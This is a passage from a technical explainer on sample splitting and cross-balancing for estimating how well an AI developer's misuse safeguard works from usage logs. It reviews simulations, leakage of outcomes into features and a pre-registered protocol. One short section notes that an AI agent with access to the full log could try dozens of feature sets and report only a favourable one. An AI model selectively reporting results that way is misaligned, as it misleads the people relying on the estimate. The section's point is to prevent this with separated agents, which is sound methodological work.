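Jin and Zubizarreta instead measure the uncertainty by drawing 1,000 datasets from the original, with replacement, and running the whole procedure on each. Their 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the estimates. This interval includes the variation from learning or selecting the features, which the formula leaves out, but it requires fitting every model 1,000 times. Resampling doesn't correct for a confounder that the selection usually misses, because most of the repetitions miss it too.

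Bootstrap resampling can also reintroduce outcome reuse, because a bootstrap dataset contains many accounts more than once. If the analyst draws the dataset before splitting it into folds, about 39% of the entries in each fold have a copy in the other fold. The models then learn from some of the outcomes that the weights should not depend on. The analyst can avoid this by splitting the original accounts first and then resampling within each fold, separately for protected and unprotected accounts.

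## How much does splitting help in simulations and real data?

Researchers can use simulations to measure how much splitting matters in a log of a given size, which theorems about large samples don't establish. They can do this because they generate the data and so know the true effect.

### Forests and the lasso

Jin and Zubizarreta simulated cross-balancing with learned features, running each setting 500 times and comparing seven estimators. One cross-balancing estimator balanced the predicted outcome and the predicted odds of treatment, and another balanced only the predicted outcome. Two more did the same balancing without splitting, so each model scored the units it had trained on. The fifth was cross-fitted AIPW. The last two were a cross-balancing estimator and an AIPW estimator that used the true functions, which are unknown in real data.

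In the first set of simulations, random forests learned the features from four or six covariates. Of the five estimators that an analyst could use in practice, cross-balancing with both features had the smallest error. Splitting improved accuracy substantially. Without it, the confidence intervals were wider and still contained the true value too rarely.

In one of the five settings, a well-known test case from Kang and Schafer (2007) with some extreme propensity scores, coverage fell for every method as the sample grew. Jin and Zubizarreta attribute this to bias in the forests. If a bias shrinks more slowly than the interval, coverage falls as the sample grows. Cross-balancing with both features still had the highest coverage in this setting, and it reached the nominal level in the other four.

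In the second set, the lasso learned the features from 100 covariates, and splitting made less difference. The unsplit version had reasonable coverage, though typically with wider intervals. Jin and Zubizarreta attribute this to the stability of the lasso. The finding also fits the earlier result for ordinary least squares, a closely related method.

Splitting did not make up for a missing feature. The estimators that balanced only the predicted outcome had too little coverage in both sets, with or without a split.

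### Why did the forests need splitting?

Reused outcomes are probably not the main reason, because these simulations contain little noise. In one design, the prognostic score, a sum of six covariates, has a variance of 8.25, while the noise has a variance of 1. In the invented log, the noise variance is about 220 times the variance of the prognostic score. The earlier error formula implies that a forest that absorbed a fifth of each unit's noise would shift the estimate in the six-covariate design by only about 2% of the gap between the groups.

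Reusing treatment status may have done more damage. Suppose the invented developer's analyst trains a forest to predict protection, and its trees sort accounts into groups of ten. Each account's own status then makes up a tenth of its prediction. Heavy users have a true propensity score of 0.625, but the forest gives them 0.66 if protected and 0.56 if not. Light users have a true score of 0.29, but the forest gives them 0.36 if protected and 0.26 if not.

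Now the analyst balances only the predicted odds. The average odds are too high for protected accounts and too low for unprotected accounts. To match the two averages, the weights must raise the share of heavy users to 98% instead of 50%, which gives a counterfactual rate of 1.97% instead of 1.25%.

This error doesn't involve outcomes, so withholding them would not prevent it. Cross-balancing prevents it because the model of protection is also fitted on the other fold. In a usage log with rare misuse, both kinds of reuse could cause errors in an unsplit forest, so splitting may matter more there than in these simulations.

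### Selected features

The simulations with selected features show which features to select, but not whether splitting helps, because every version that selects features also splits the data. Jin and Zubizarreta simulated 1,000 units with 100 covariates, only a few of which mattered, and compared four choices: features that predict the outcome, features that predict treatment, the union of the two, and all 100 without selection.

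The union gave the most accurate estimates. It also gave narrower intervals than balancing every feature, although the lasso typically kept ten features or fewer. Selecting on the outcome alone did worse in one setting, where two important features were only weakly related to the outcome. Selecting on treatment alone had larger errors and poor coverage in the other two settings.

They then replaced the 100 covariates with a large dictionary of powers and smooth curves built from ten covariates. Balancing the whole dictionary led to much larger errors and poorer coverage than balancing the union. Selecting on the outcome alone was competitive this time.

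The earlier calculation for the invented log is still the best guide to the effect of the split itself. In that calculation, reusing outcomes to select features lowered the coverage of the confidence interval.

The study of binge drinking and blood pressure has a similar limitation. Jin and Zubizarreta used data from a US health survey for 2017 to March 2020 to estimate the counterfactual mean for binge drinkers in 36 ways, combining three selection methods, four dictionaries and three choices of which selected features to balance. Adding cubic terms to the raw covariates visibly changed the estimates. Further additions made the intervals slightly longer but barely changed the weights, and features learned from random forests gave a similar estimate.

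This agreement suggests that the exact choice among the larger dictionaries matters little. But all 36 estimates could share the same bias, and nobody knows the true answer to check them against. There is also no unsplit estimate to compare them with.

### Forest kernel balancing

Shen and colleagues were able to compare their estimates with an experiment. Their method, forest kernel balancing, balances the forest-based similarities mentioned earlier. The steps are:

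1. Set aside some of the control units as a pilot sample and train a forest on their outcomes.
2. Run the remaining controls and the treated units through the forest. The similarity of two units is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf, the final group into which a tree sorts them. Two units that share a leaf in 60 of 100 trees have a similarity of 0.6.
3. Summarise the table of similarities with a few principal components, new features that capture as much of its variation as possible.
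4. Find weights that balance these components and, preferably, the raw covariates too.
5. Repeat with other splits and average the estimates.

They tried both random forests and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which combine many small trees. For comparison, they used a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two units using only the distance between their covariates, without using outcomes. The next table gives the root-mean-square error relative to the true effect in 1,000 simulated datasets. Balancing the raw covariates alone gave an error of 0.23.

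| Balanced together with the raw covariates | 5 components | 25 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| BART | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Learning from outcomes clearly helped here. But without the raw covariates, the random forest with five components had an error of 0.53, more than twice the error from using the raw covariates alone. A few components can miss simple differences between the groups.

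The comparison also favours the forests in one respect, because they learned from about 500 additional controls, drawn separately from the 1,000 units in the analysis. A real analyst would have to set aside some of their own data for this. The simulation also doesn't include a forest trained and applied on the same units, so it tests outcome-guided features rather than splitting.

### A test against an experiment

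The experiment, which Keller and colleagues published in 2025, had 2,200 participants. Each said whether they would prefer training in mathematics or vocabulary, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of the two. Among those who preferred mathematics, 288 received mathematics training and 319 received vocabulary training. Comparing these two groups gives an experimental estimate of 0.79 for the effect on mathematics scores, with a standard error of 0.28.

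Shen and colleagues then replaced the 319 with 817 people who had preferred vocabulary and received it. This creates confounding like that in observational data, because people who prefer mathematics may do better at it anyway. They tested whether adjusting for 25 other covariates could recover the experimental result.

On the original data, every method gave a similar estimate, consistent with the experiment. When the researchers replaced each continuous covariate $x$ with $\log(x+1)$, the estimates from the raw covariates and the Gaussian kernel moved well away from 0.79, and their confidence intervals nearly excluded it. The forest estimates stayed much closer to 0.79.

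This change has little effect on trees because they split on thresholds. A split at "more than 100 messages" picks out the same accounts whether the log stores the count or its logarithm. A method that balances averages can give different results on the two scales. Trees could therefore be useful for usage logs, where message counts are heavily skewed and an analyst may not know which scale best predicts misuse. But the researchers created this difficulty themselves, and the forests had no visible advantage before the change. The benchmark is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 1.34.

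### The cost in effective sample size

In this test, balancing the raw covariates left an effective sample size of about 211 controls, and the Gaussian kernel left 216. The cross-fitted random forest left 94, and BART left 104. Shen and colleagues attribute the reduction to cross-fitting.

Their second application supports that explanation. It compared the schooling of 462 young men in Uganda who had been abducted by a rebel group with that of 279 who had not. The Gaussian kernel's effective sample size was 171 without cross-fitting and 76 with it, almost the same as the random forest's 78, so the drop seems to come from the split rather than the forest.

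These numbers may overstate the loss. They are about what one would expect from counting only half the controls at a time, and averaging the estimates from the two halves recovers much of the lost precision. In the invented log, exactly balancing heavy use gives each fold an effective sample size of 19,200, for a total of 38,400, the same as without a split. Still, the forest estimates in the Ugandan study also had wider confidence intervals, so with only 279 controls, splitting probably did reduce precision.

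### Splitting or larger leaves?

*Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* proposes a related method in which the forest predicts treatment and outcome together. It recommends sample splitting, but its simulations compare the method only with other methods. *Cross-Fitting for Debiased Kernel Estimation*, part of the documentation for the accompanying forestBalance software, compares split and unsplit estimates on simulated data with 5,000 units, 50 covariates and no treatment effect.

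The main result is a bias of 0.191 without splitting and 0.002 with it. But the unsplit forest also required only 10 units per leaf, while the cross-fitted one required 75. A second demonstration varies the leaf size of the cross-fitted estimator, so we can separate the effect of splitting from that of leaf size.

| Minimum leaf size | Bias without splitting | Bias with two folds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.102 |
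| 75 | not reported | 0.002 and −0.010 (two runs) |

At a leaf size of 10, splitting reduces the bias by 0.089, a little less than half of the headline improvement. The rest comes from the larger leaves.

Even after a split, balancing on a forest with small leaves can fail to remove some of the real differences between the groups, because two units may share a small leaf by chance rather than because they are alike. By the earlier error formula, larger leaves should also help an unsplit forest, but the documentation doesn't report the average bias in that case. It does give estimates for one dataset of 2,000 units with no true effect, where the package's default settings produced −0.03 with splitting and −0.02 without.

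Each average comes from only two simulated datasets. For comparison, forestBalance includes an estimator that uses the true propensity scores and is therefore almost unbiased. Its average error was 0.023, which must be mostly chance, so the 0.002 could easily be chance too.

The bias varies just as erratically with the number of folds. With ten covariates, it was 0.091 for two folds, 0.025 for three, 0.103 for five and 0.207 for ten. The recommended range in forestBalance is two to five folds, but an analyst would need hundreds of datasets to confirm that. The demonstration gives some evidence that leaf size matters, but less that any particular setting removes the bias.

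### When splitting matters less

In a much larger simulation, splitting hardly affected bias. Ellul, Carlin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning methods and use of sample splitting*, studied AIPW and targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which uses a treatment model to correct an outcome model's predictions before averaging them. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 20 scenarios, modelled on an Australian study of infants. Each dataset had 200 to 2,000 children and 14 or 87 confounders. For each dataset they combined several prediction methods, with no cross-fitting or with two, five or ten folds.

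The bias was similar with and without cross-fitting. The standard errors were generally more accurate with it, and coverage was closer to 95%. The number of folds made little difference.

This is compatible with the large distortion in the invented log because AIPW takes its weights from the treatment model, so noise that the outcome model fits doesn't change them. The standard error is still too small, because the analyst calculates it from the outcome model's prediction errors, which overfitting shrinks. The results of Ellul and colleagues are a poor reason to skip the split when balancing a learned risk score, because fitted noise does change the weights there.

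Cross-fitting didn't solve every problem. In the scenarios with 87 confounders, the cross-fitted standard errors became less accurate as the sample grew, and coverage fell. Unlike TMLE, cross-fitted AIPW also gave absurd results in a few datasets. In one scenario, two such datasets out of 2,000 raised the average error in the standard error from 4.5% to 87.5%.

### Stable learners

Some prediction methods depend so little on any one observation that an analyst can train and apply them on the same data. *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* (Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern, 2022) gives a condition for this. A method is stable enough if replacing one unit's record with a fresh draw from the population and retraining changes its predictions, both for that unit and for a new one, by an amount that typically shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the sample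 size.

With such a method, estimators like AIPW can have valid confidence intervals without a split, but the models' errors must still be smaller than $n^{-1/4}$. Without a split, the models can be fit on all the data, which matters most in small and moderate samples. Chen and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the change shrinks at exactly $n^{-1/2}$ and the argument fails, so the stability condition can't be relaxed much.

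Their main example is bagging, which averages many models, each trained on a random subsample. Bagging is stable enough if the subsamples grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. As a rough guide, $\sqrt n$ is about 245 for the 60,000 unprotected accounts in the invented log. A subsample of that size would contain only about two accounts that misused the system, so each model would have little to learn from.

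The guarantee doesn't extend to balancing a learned score. Suppose each model in the bag predicts an account's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar account in its subsample. An account is in a given subsample with probability 245/60,000, or 0.41%, and is then its own closest match. Its average prediction across the bag therefore includes about 0.41% of its own noise. By the earlier formula, balancing this score would give an error of about 0.40 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.45 points from making no adjustment.

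### A method that reuses outcomes on purpose

Wainstein (2024), in *Targeted Function Balancing*, proposes weights that depend on the control group's outcomes without requiring a split. The analyst first regresses the outcome on the features among the controls, which gives coefficients $\hat\beta$ with an estimated covariance matrix $\hat V$. Let $\Delta(w)$ be the gaps in the features that remain after weighting. The analyst then finds the non-negative weights, averaging one, that minimise

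$$\left[c\,\big\|\hat V^{1/2}\Delta(w)\big\| + \big|\hat\beta^\top\Delta(w)\big|\right]^2 + \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n_0^2}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} w_i^2.$$

The $\hat\beta$ term is the remaining gap in the predicted outcome. The $\hat V$ term penalises gaps in features whose coefficients are uncertain, in case the regression is wrong. The constant $c$ depends on the number of features and on how cautious the analyst wants to be. The last term, in which $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance, limits how uneven the weights can be.

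By design, these weights can leave some features out of balance. For example, if one feature has a coefficient of 10 and three others each have a coefficient of 1, a gap of −0.01 in the first cancels a gap of 1/30 in each of the other three. Allowing these gaps can preserve precision when the three are hard to balance.

Wainstein tested the method on two designs, with 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 units each. The bias was minimal in both. In the first design, its root-mean-square error was about two thirds that of two methods that ignore outcomes. In the second, which had 209 candidate features, its error was less than half that of ordinary approximate balancing. Wainstein also shows that the method can be biased if the regression models the outcome poorly.

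Reusing outcomes therefore doesn't always produce a large bias. The penalty on gaps in the features probably helps, because a single learned score no longer determines the weights. But outcomes in these designs were also much less noisy than in a usage log. The prognostic score explained about 60% of the variation in outcomes in the first design and 50% in the second, compared with less than 0.5% in the invented log.

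Under the earlier formula for balancing a single learned score, if the score absorbed 1% of each unit's noise, the error in the second design would be about 1% of the gap between the groups. In the invented log, the error was 213% of the gap. Low bias in these simulations is therefore weak evidence that an analyst can safely reuse outcomes as rare as misuse.

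## How should usage logs be split?

Cross-balancing prevents outcome reuse only if the outcomes in one fold contain no information about the noise in the other. Jin and Zubizarreta ensure this by assuming that every record is an independent draw from one population. Usage logs don't meet that assumption, because thousands of messages can come from one account and one customer can own hundreds of accounts. Some features also come from models trained on the whole log, so they can contain information about outcomes in both folds before the analyst splits the log.

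### Keep each account in one fold

If the analyst splits the log by conversation, an account with 20 conversations has about ten in each fold. All 20 rows have the same outcome, because the outcome is whether the account misused the system during the period. A forest trained on fold 2 groups rows by features such as the account's opening date and country, which are the same for all of an account's conversations. The account's rows in fold 1, which the forest will score, therefore land in the same groups as its rows in fold 2.

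In a group of 100 rows, those ten rows make up a tenth of the prediction, so the account's own outcome contributes a tenth of its score. This happens even though the forest was not trained on the rows it is scoring. If the analyst balances only this score, the earlier error formula with $a = 0.1$ gives an error of 2.8 percentage points. The forest that sorted whole accounts into groups of 100, without any split, had an error of only 0.96 points.

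The remedy is to assign whole accounts, rather than individual rows, to folds. For panel data, which follow the same units over time, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule of keeping all of a unit's observations in one fold.

Linked accounts can cause a milder version of this leak. Suppose every unprotected account has a twin with the same features and the same owner, and the noise in the twins' outcomes is correlated at 0.3. If the analyst assigns accounts to folds at random, half of the twin pairs end up in opposite folds. With groups of 100 accounts, balancing only the learned score gives an error of about 0.14 points, twice the standard error of the counterfactual rate.

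The analyst should put accounts that share a payment card, a device or an organisation in the same fold. Links can form chains, so if A shares a card with B and B shares a device with C, all three belong in the same fold. It is better to ignore weak links, such as a shared public network address, because they can join thousands of unrelated accounts. Economists often split by group too. For example, *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of new industries in Puerto Rico, keeps all observations from the same municipality in one fold.

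### The case for ignoring the links

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, argue that correlated units usually don't need to be kept in the same fold. They prove that an ordinary random split still removes the bias from overfitting in large samples, even if units in different folds are correlated. They reason that the split only has to make a certain average error vanish, and an average can converge without independence as long as each unit is correlated with few others.

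Their simulations support this. In data with two overlapping kinds of groups, a random split had much less bias and variance in small samples than a scheme that kept the folds independent. In network data, a random split did better than a method that drops correlated units from the training folds, because dropping them leaves less data to train on.

Fuhr and Papies (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Double Machine Learning meets Panel Data* by simulating 100 units over 50 periods with strongly correlated errors. They compared five ways of splitting the data, and the choice hardly affected most estimates. The main exception was splitting by unit, which caused a large bias when the models had to learn a separate effect for each unit, because a model can't learn the effect of a unit missing from its training data. They advise against splitting by unit if such effects are plausible.

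These results don't justify splitting a safeguard log by conversation. The proof by Balkus and colleagues excludes perfectly correlated units, and rows that repeat one account's outcome are perfectly correlated. Their simulations also use estimators like AIPW, in which noise in the outcome model doesn't change the weights. The exception that Fuhr and Papies found doesn't apply either, because when each account has only one outcome, an "account effect" learned from the other fold is mostly that outcome.

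It is less clear that linked accounts need to be kept together. A random split by account may do no harm if the groups are small and the accounts within them are weakly correlated. But keeping them together has little downside when there are thousands of groups, and the example of the twins suggests that even pairs can matter when misuse is rare.

### Overlapping groups and time

Some accounts belong to two kinds of group, such as an organisation and a third-party app through which its staff use the system. Keeping both kinds whole may be impossible, since organisations might each use several apps that also serve other organisations. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) solves this by dividing the organisations into folds and, separately, the apps. Two folds of each give four blocks of accounts. To score one block, the analyst trains only on accounts in a different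 organisation fold and a different app fold, which leaves a single block.

In the invented log, a block would contain about 120 unprotected accounts that misused the system. According to *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026), such blocks may contain only a few independent groups, even if they have many records. Given these limits and the simulations by Balkus and colleagues, an analyst should probably split by the kind of group whose records are more strongly correlated and account for the other kind in the standard error.

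A similar problem arises when the unit of analysis is a week rather than an account. Neighbouring weeks resemble each other, so a random split puts similar weeks in both the training data and the fold being scored. Fuhr and Papies describe a "neighbours-left-out" method, in which the analyst divides the period into at least ten consecutive folds and leaves the folds on either side of the scored one out of the training data. In the time-series simulation by Balkus and colleagues, this method did about as well as a random split, but they caution that using future data to predict the past may not make sense for some questions.

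If the developer protects accounts in waves, the same account may appear in the log twice, as unprotected in spring and protected in summer. Both records belong in the same fold. This situation doesn't arise in the invented log, because each account has one outcome for the same 90 days.

### The cost in precision

Even a perfect split doesn't make linked accounts as informative as independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

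$$1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of accounts per group and $r$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two accounts in the same group. The variance of an average is larger by this factor than it would be with independent accounts.

Suppose the 60,000 unprotected accounts belong to 3,000 organisations with 20 accounts each, and $r$ is 0.05. Even an $r$ this low implies that organisations' misuse rates have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$, so the accounts carry about as much information as 30,800 independent ones, before any loss from uneven weights.

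If the protected accounts have the same structure and no organisation has both protected and unprotected accounts, standard errors grow by about 40%. In the earlier worked run, the estimate that the safeguard prevented misuse in 254 accounts would have a 95% interval from about 166 to 342, instead of 191 to 317. The narrower interval would contain the true value only about 84% of the time.

Groups of unequal size are worse. If 55,000 accounts are unlinked and one organisation owns the other 5,000, the design effect is about 22. Its behaviour then dominates the estimate, and more splitting can't change that. It is better to report such an organisation separately and estimate the effect for the remaining accounts.

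A cluster-robust standard error allows for the links without an estimate of $r$. The earlier formula squares each account's contribution to the error and adds up the squares. The cluster-robust version adds up the contributions within each group $g$ before squaring:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}^2 = \sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}\psi_i\Big)^2, \qquad \psi_i = \begin{cases}\{Y_i-\tilde m(X_i)-\bar d\,\}/n_1 & \text{if } T_i=1,\\ -\hat w_i\,\{Y_i-\tilde m(X_i)\}/n_0 & \text{if } T_i=0.\end{cases}$$

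This also works for organisations that have both protected and unprotected accounts. It requires many groups, none of which dominates the data. An analyst who uses the bootstrap should resample whole groups within each fold. Balkus and colleagues see little need for special splits but agree that the standard error must allow for correlation.

### Leakage through the feature pipeline

Assigning accounts correctly doesn't help if the features already contain the outcomes. Many features in a usage log, such as topic labels, risk scores, and embeddings (lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text), come from other models.

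*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) examines the risks of using the same documents to invent a measure and to estimate an effect. Researchers who do this may overfit, and their measure may depend on who received the treatment. In the paper's example, two of four people receive a treatment, then all four write something. Treated people write about polarisation or candidates' morals, and untreated people write about taxes or immigration. The texts contain either two topics or all four, depending on who happens to be treated, so researchers who repeated the experiment could end up measuring different things.

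An analyst might define misuse by clustering the flagged conversations in the log. If the safeguard blocks one type of request early, that type may never form a cluster. Egami and colleagues recommend developing the measure on one half of the documents and using the other half only once, to estimate the effect. They don't swap the halves, which is sensible for an outcome measure because each half could produce a different definition of misuse, and the average of the two estimates would then be hard to interpret. The definition should therefore come from outside the study data and be the same in both folds. Adjustment features can differ between folds because each fold has its own balance conditions.

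Outcomes can leak less visibly through adjustment features. Shen and colleagues note that their forest-based similarities depend only on baseline features, although the forest used outcomes to learn which features matter. A misuse classifier can have the same problem. Suppose the developer retrains its classifier every week on confirmed violations, and the analyst runs the latest version on messages from before the safeguard. The classifier has then learned from outcomes in the study period, even though it scores only earlier messages. If it adds 1% of each unprotected account's noise to that account's score, balancing on the score alone gives the same 0.96-point error as before, even if the analyst then splits the accounts perfectly.

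The safest choice is a classifier whose training ended before the safeguard went live. Analysts should also check whether the log contains the original scores or ones recalculated later with a newer model.

Steps that use only pre-safeguard features can use data from both folds, but fold 1's weights must not depend on fold 1's outcomes. Models that predict protection status must also be fitted separately for each fold, because they can overfit.

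| Step | Where to do it |
|---|---|
| Define misuse and the study period | Once, before looking at outcomes |
| Scale, cap or fill in pre-safeguard features | Once, on all accounts |
| Compute embeddings with a model trained on other data | Once, on all accounts |
| Group pre-safeguard messages into topics, without outcomes | Once, if the number of topics is fixed in advance |
| Adapt an embedding model or choose topics using misuse | On the opposite fold |
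| Train a risk score or misuse classifier on study outcomes | On the opposite fold |
| Model protection | On the opposite fold |
| Select features, or tune settings using outcomes | On the opposite fold |

Egami and colleagues more strictly require researchers to keep the test documents out of even the preprocessing, but in their studies the text is itself the outcome or the treatment. An analyst who isn't sure whether a step uses outcomes should repeat it on each fold. *Inference after discretizing time-varying unobserved heterogeneity* (2024) illustrates the risk of not doing so. Its estimator groups similar units before running a regression, and with hierarchical clustering it performed poorly in simulations without cross-fitting.

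### Analysts and AI agents who have seen the results

The split fails if an investigator suggests features after studying the misuse cases in both folds. A program can train on fold 2 and then start afresh on fold 1, but the investigator can't forget what they have read. The split also fails if an analyst runs the whole procedure, dislikes the estimate and changes the list of candidate features, even if every run splits the data correctly.

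AI agents make it easier to do this by accident. An agent with access to the full log can try 50 feature sets in an afternoon and report one. It can also learn the results indirectly, from a dashboard, saved notes or an earlier conversation. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use language models to suggest how two groups of texts differ. They stress that researchers need to split the sample to test these suggestions statistically, and need people to label texts to check them.

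Cross-balancing with agents requires two agents. One sees the outcomes in fold 2 and writes the feature list for fold 1, and the other does the reverse. Neither sees the other's notes or any estimate, and a fixed script runs the remaining steps. Access permissions keep the agents separate more reliably than instructions do, and Egami and colleagues suggest that a third party can withhold the data. Agents have one advantage over human analysts because the developer can start a new session with no memory of the other fold.

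### When misuse is rare

If the misuse rate were 0.01% instead of 0.8%, a fold with 30,000 unprotected accounts would contain, on average, about three that misused the system, down from 240, and would have a 5% chance of containing none. Three cases are too few for any method to select features reliably.

Stratifying the split means dividing the accounts into similar groups and splitting each group evenly, which makes the folds more alike. The analyst should stratify on facts from before the safeguard, such as protection status, organisation size and heavy use. Stratifying on misuse would let outcomes influence the split. It would also bring little benefit, because a random split of 480 independent misuse cases typically puts 240 in each fold, give or take about 11, and an even split of six cases still leaves only three in each.

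Using more folds gives each model more training data. With five folds instead of two, each model trains on 384 cases rather than 240, but the analyst must balance accounts within groups of 12,000 rather than 30,000. Balancing these smaller groups is manageable with a few features but risky with many.

Data from before the safeguard existed can help much more, because no account was protected then and every account's record shows misuse without it. If the invented log had an earlier 90-day period with the same accounts and rates, it would contain 980 misusing accounts. The analyst can use this period to choose features without using any study outcomes, as long as the features were recorded before the period began. The model may still overfit, but it will fit noise from both the accounts that later became protected and those that didn't, so the two groups' scores remain comparable.

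The drawback is that misuse changes, so features chosen from old data may no longer matter. This can leave the groups unbalanced on newer warning signs, but it doesn't reintroduce outcome reuse. Egami and colleagues likewise allow outside documents in the training half if they are similar enough to help.

A pilot sample from the study period is less attractive. In *stratamatch*, Aikens, Rigdon and colleagues (2020) demonstrate their software by setting aside 10% of the controls as a pilot sample, 766 people in a simulated study of 10,000. They recommend this when controls are plentiful and advise against it when they are scarce, as misusing accounts are in a usage log.

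At a rate of 0.01%, four earlier periods with 100,000 accounts each would provide about 40 cases. That may be enough to check a short list of features from abuse investigators, but not to search 300 features. The estimate would still be imprecise whichever features were chosen, because the study period has only six unprotected cases, which gives the counterfactual rate a standard error of at least 40% of its value.

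### Repeat the split, but don't choose among the results

A different random seed puts different accounts in each fold and gives a different estimate. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) describes this extra variance as the drawback of cross-fitting. It tests a form of cross-fitting that trains the treatment and outcome models on separate folds, using a dataset on quitting smoking and weight gain. Across 100 repeated splits, two such estimators gave 3.37 and 3.36 kg, in line with the other methods, but their estimates from single splits varied more.

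The seed will hardly affect the estimate if nearly every split selects the same few features, but it can matter a lot if only some splits select a feature with a large gap between the groups. In that case, the spread of the estimates across seeds is a useful warning.

The usual solution is to repeat the whole procedure with many seeds and take the mean or median. The mean, which Abadie and colleagues used, draws on every estimate. The median is safer if a few splits produce absurd weights. For the median, Chernozhukov and colleagues' 2018 paper on double machine learning adds the disagreement between splits to the variance:

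$$\hat\tau = \operatorname{median}_s\,\hat\tau_s, \qquad \widehat{\text{SE}}^2 = \operatorname{median}_s\left\{\widehat{\text{SE}}_s^2 + (\hat\tau_s-\hat\tau)^2\right\},$$

where $s$ runs over the splits. The analyst must not divide the standard error by ten because there are 100 splits. They all use the same accounts, so repetition removes only the randomness of the split.

Choosing a seed because of the estimate it gives brings the bias back. Each split is valid on its own, but the choice among them uses the outcomes in both folds. Suppose estimates from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, half the standard error of the safeguard's estimated effect in the worked run. The most favourable of 100 seeds will exaggerate the effect by about 0.10 points on average, or 40 accounts. Its nominal 95% interval will contain the true effect only about three quarters of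 the time.

### A protocol

1. Before anyone looks at outcomes from the study period, write down the definition of misuse, the period, the candidate features, the selection method, the tolerance, the number of folds, the list of seeds and the way of combining the estimates.
2. Save every feature as it stood when the safeguard went live, and record when the training of each model behind a feature ended.
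3. Link accounts that share an owner, and decide how to treat any group large enough to dominate the estimate.
4. Use earlier periods to predict how many misusing accounts each fold will contain. If there will be only a handful, choose the features from earlier data and expert advice.
5. Assign whole groups of accounts to folds at random, stratified on facts from before the safeguard.
6. Store each fold's outcomes separately, and give no person or agent who chooses features for a fold access to that fold's outcomes.
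7. Learn or select the features for each fold on the other folds, including all training and tuning that uses outcomes or protection status.
8. Compute the weights, check the balance and the effective sample size, and fix any problems before combining the weights with the outcomes.
9. Run the estimation script once for each listed seed, with standard errors that allow for linked accounts.
10. Report the combined estimate, the spread across seeds and the number of misusing accounts per fold. Label any analysis that somebody thought of after seeing the results as exploratory, and test it on a later period.

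## Which errors remain however the sample is split?

Splitting the sample keeps the noise in an account's outcome out of that account's weight, but it doesn't correct for facts missing from the log or violations that reviewers never saw. Both can make the estimate wrong even when the analyst follows this protocol exactly, and the resulting errors don't shrink as the log grows.

### Reasons for protection that the log does not record

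Suppose the invented developer's staff also switched the safeguard on for accounts that somebody had warned them about, and never entered the warnings in the log. Among heavy and light users alike, suspected accounts make up 10% of the protected group and 2% of the unprotected group. Without the safeguard, a suspected account is 5 percentage points more likely to misuse the system than another account with the same features. After the analyst balances heavy use, the error in the counterfactual rate is

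$$-(0.10 - 0.02)\times 5 = -0.4 \text{ points}.$$

If the figures in the log are unchanged, the estimated counterfactual rate is still 1.25%, but the true rate is now 1.65%. The safeguard prevented misuse in 410 accounts, but the estimate is 250. Even the true propensity weights would leave this gap, because they balance only the recorded features, which do not include the warnings.

When staff apply a safeguard to accounts they suspect, for reasons the logs don't record, the safeguard will usually look less effective than it is. Its effect will be overstated instead if risky accounts avoid it. For example, someone who plans to misuse the system might ask for an exemption or choose a product without the safeguard.

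### How well have platform logs reproduced experiments?

Researchers cannot detect hidden confounding from a log alone, but they can measure it when the same platform has also run an experiment. Two large studies at Facebook did this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments with about 7.9 billion observations. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a control group or to a test group that was eligible to see an ad. To imitate an analyst without an experiment, the researchers ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for over 5,000 features, including users' interests, their recent purchases and Facebook's predictions of how they would respond. One of their methods was double machine learning, which uses cross-fitting. The table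 gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave medians three to five times too high.

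Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, had more success. They asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In an experiment, Facebook randomly hid a small percentage of these posts from users who would otherwise have seen them, which gave 220 million observations. They then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million observations of users who, for ordinary reasons, had not seen a friend share the link.

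The unadjusted estimate of the effect was 320% too high. Adjusting for demographic features barely reduced the bias. Adjusting for a single measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it, and adjusting for over 3,700 past behaviours removed more than 97%, leaving an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

The difference most likely comes from how people came to be exposed. Facebook chooses ads in an auction that uses data about the user at that moment, and platforms typically don't keep those data. Gordon and colleagues therefore call their result more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". By contrast, what a person's friends share depends largely on common interests, which years of past sharing reveal well.

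An error of a given size also matters more when the true effect is small. A campaign with the median figures for purchases would have a true lift of 5% and an estimated lift of 24%, so its estimated counterfactual purchase rate would be 1.05/1.24 of the true one, or 15% too low. The same relative error in the invented log would lower the estimated counterfactual rate from 1.25% to 1.06%. A safeguard that prevents half of misuse would then appear to prevent 41%, which is still a useful answer, but one that prevents 5% would appear to increase misuse by 12%.

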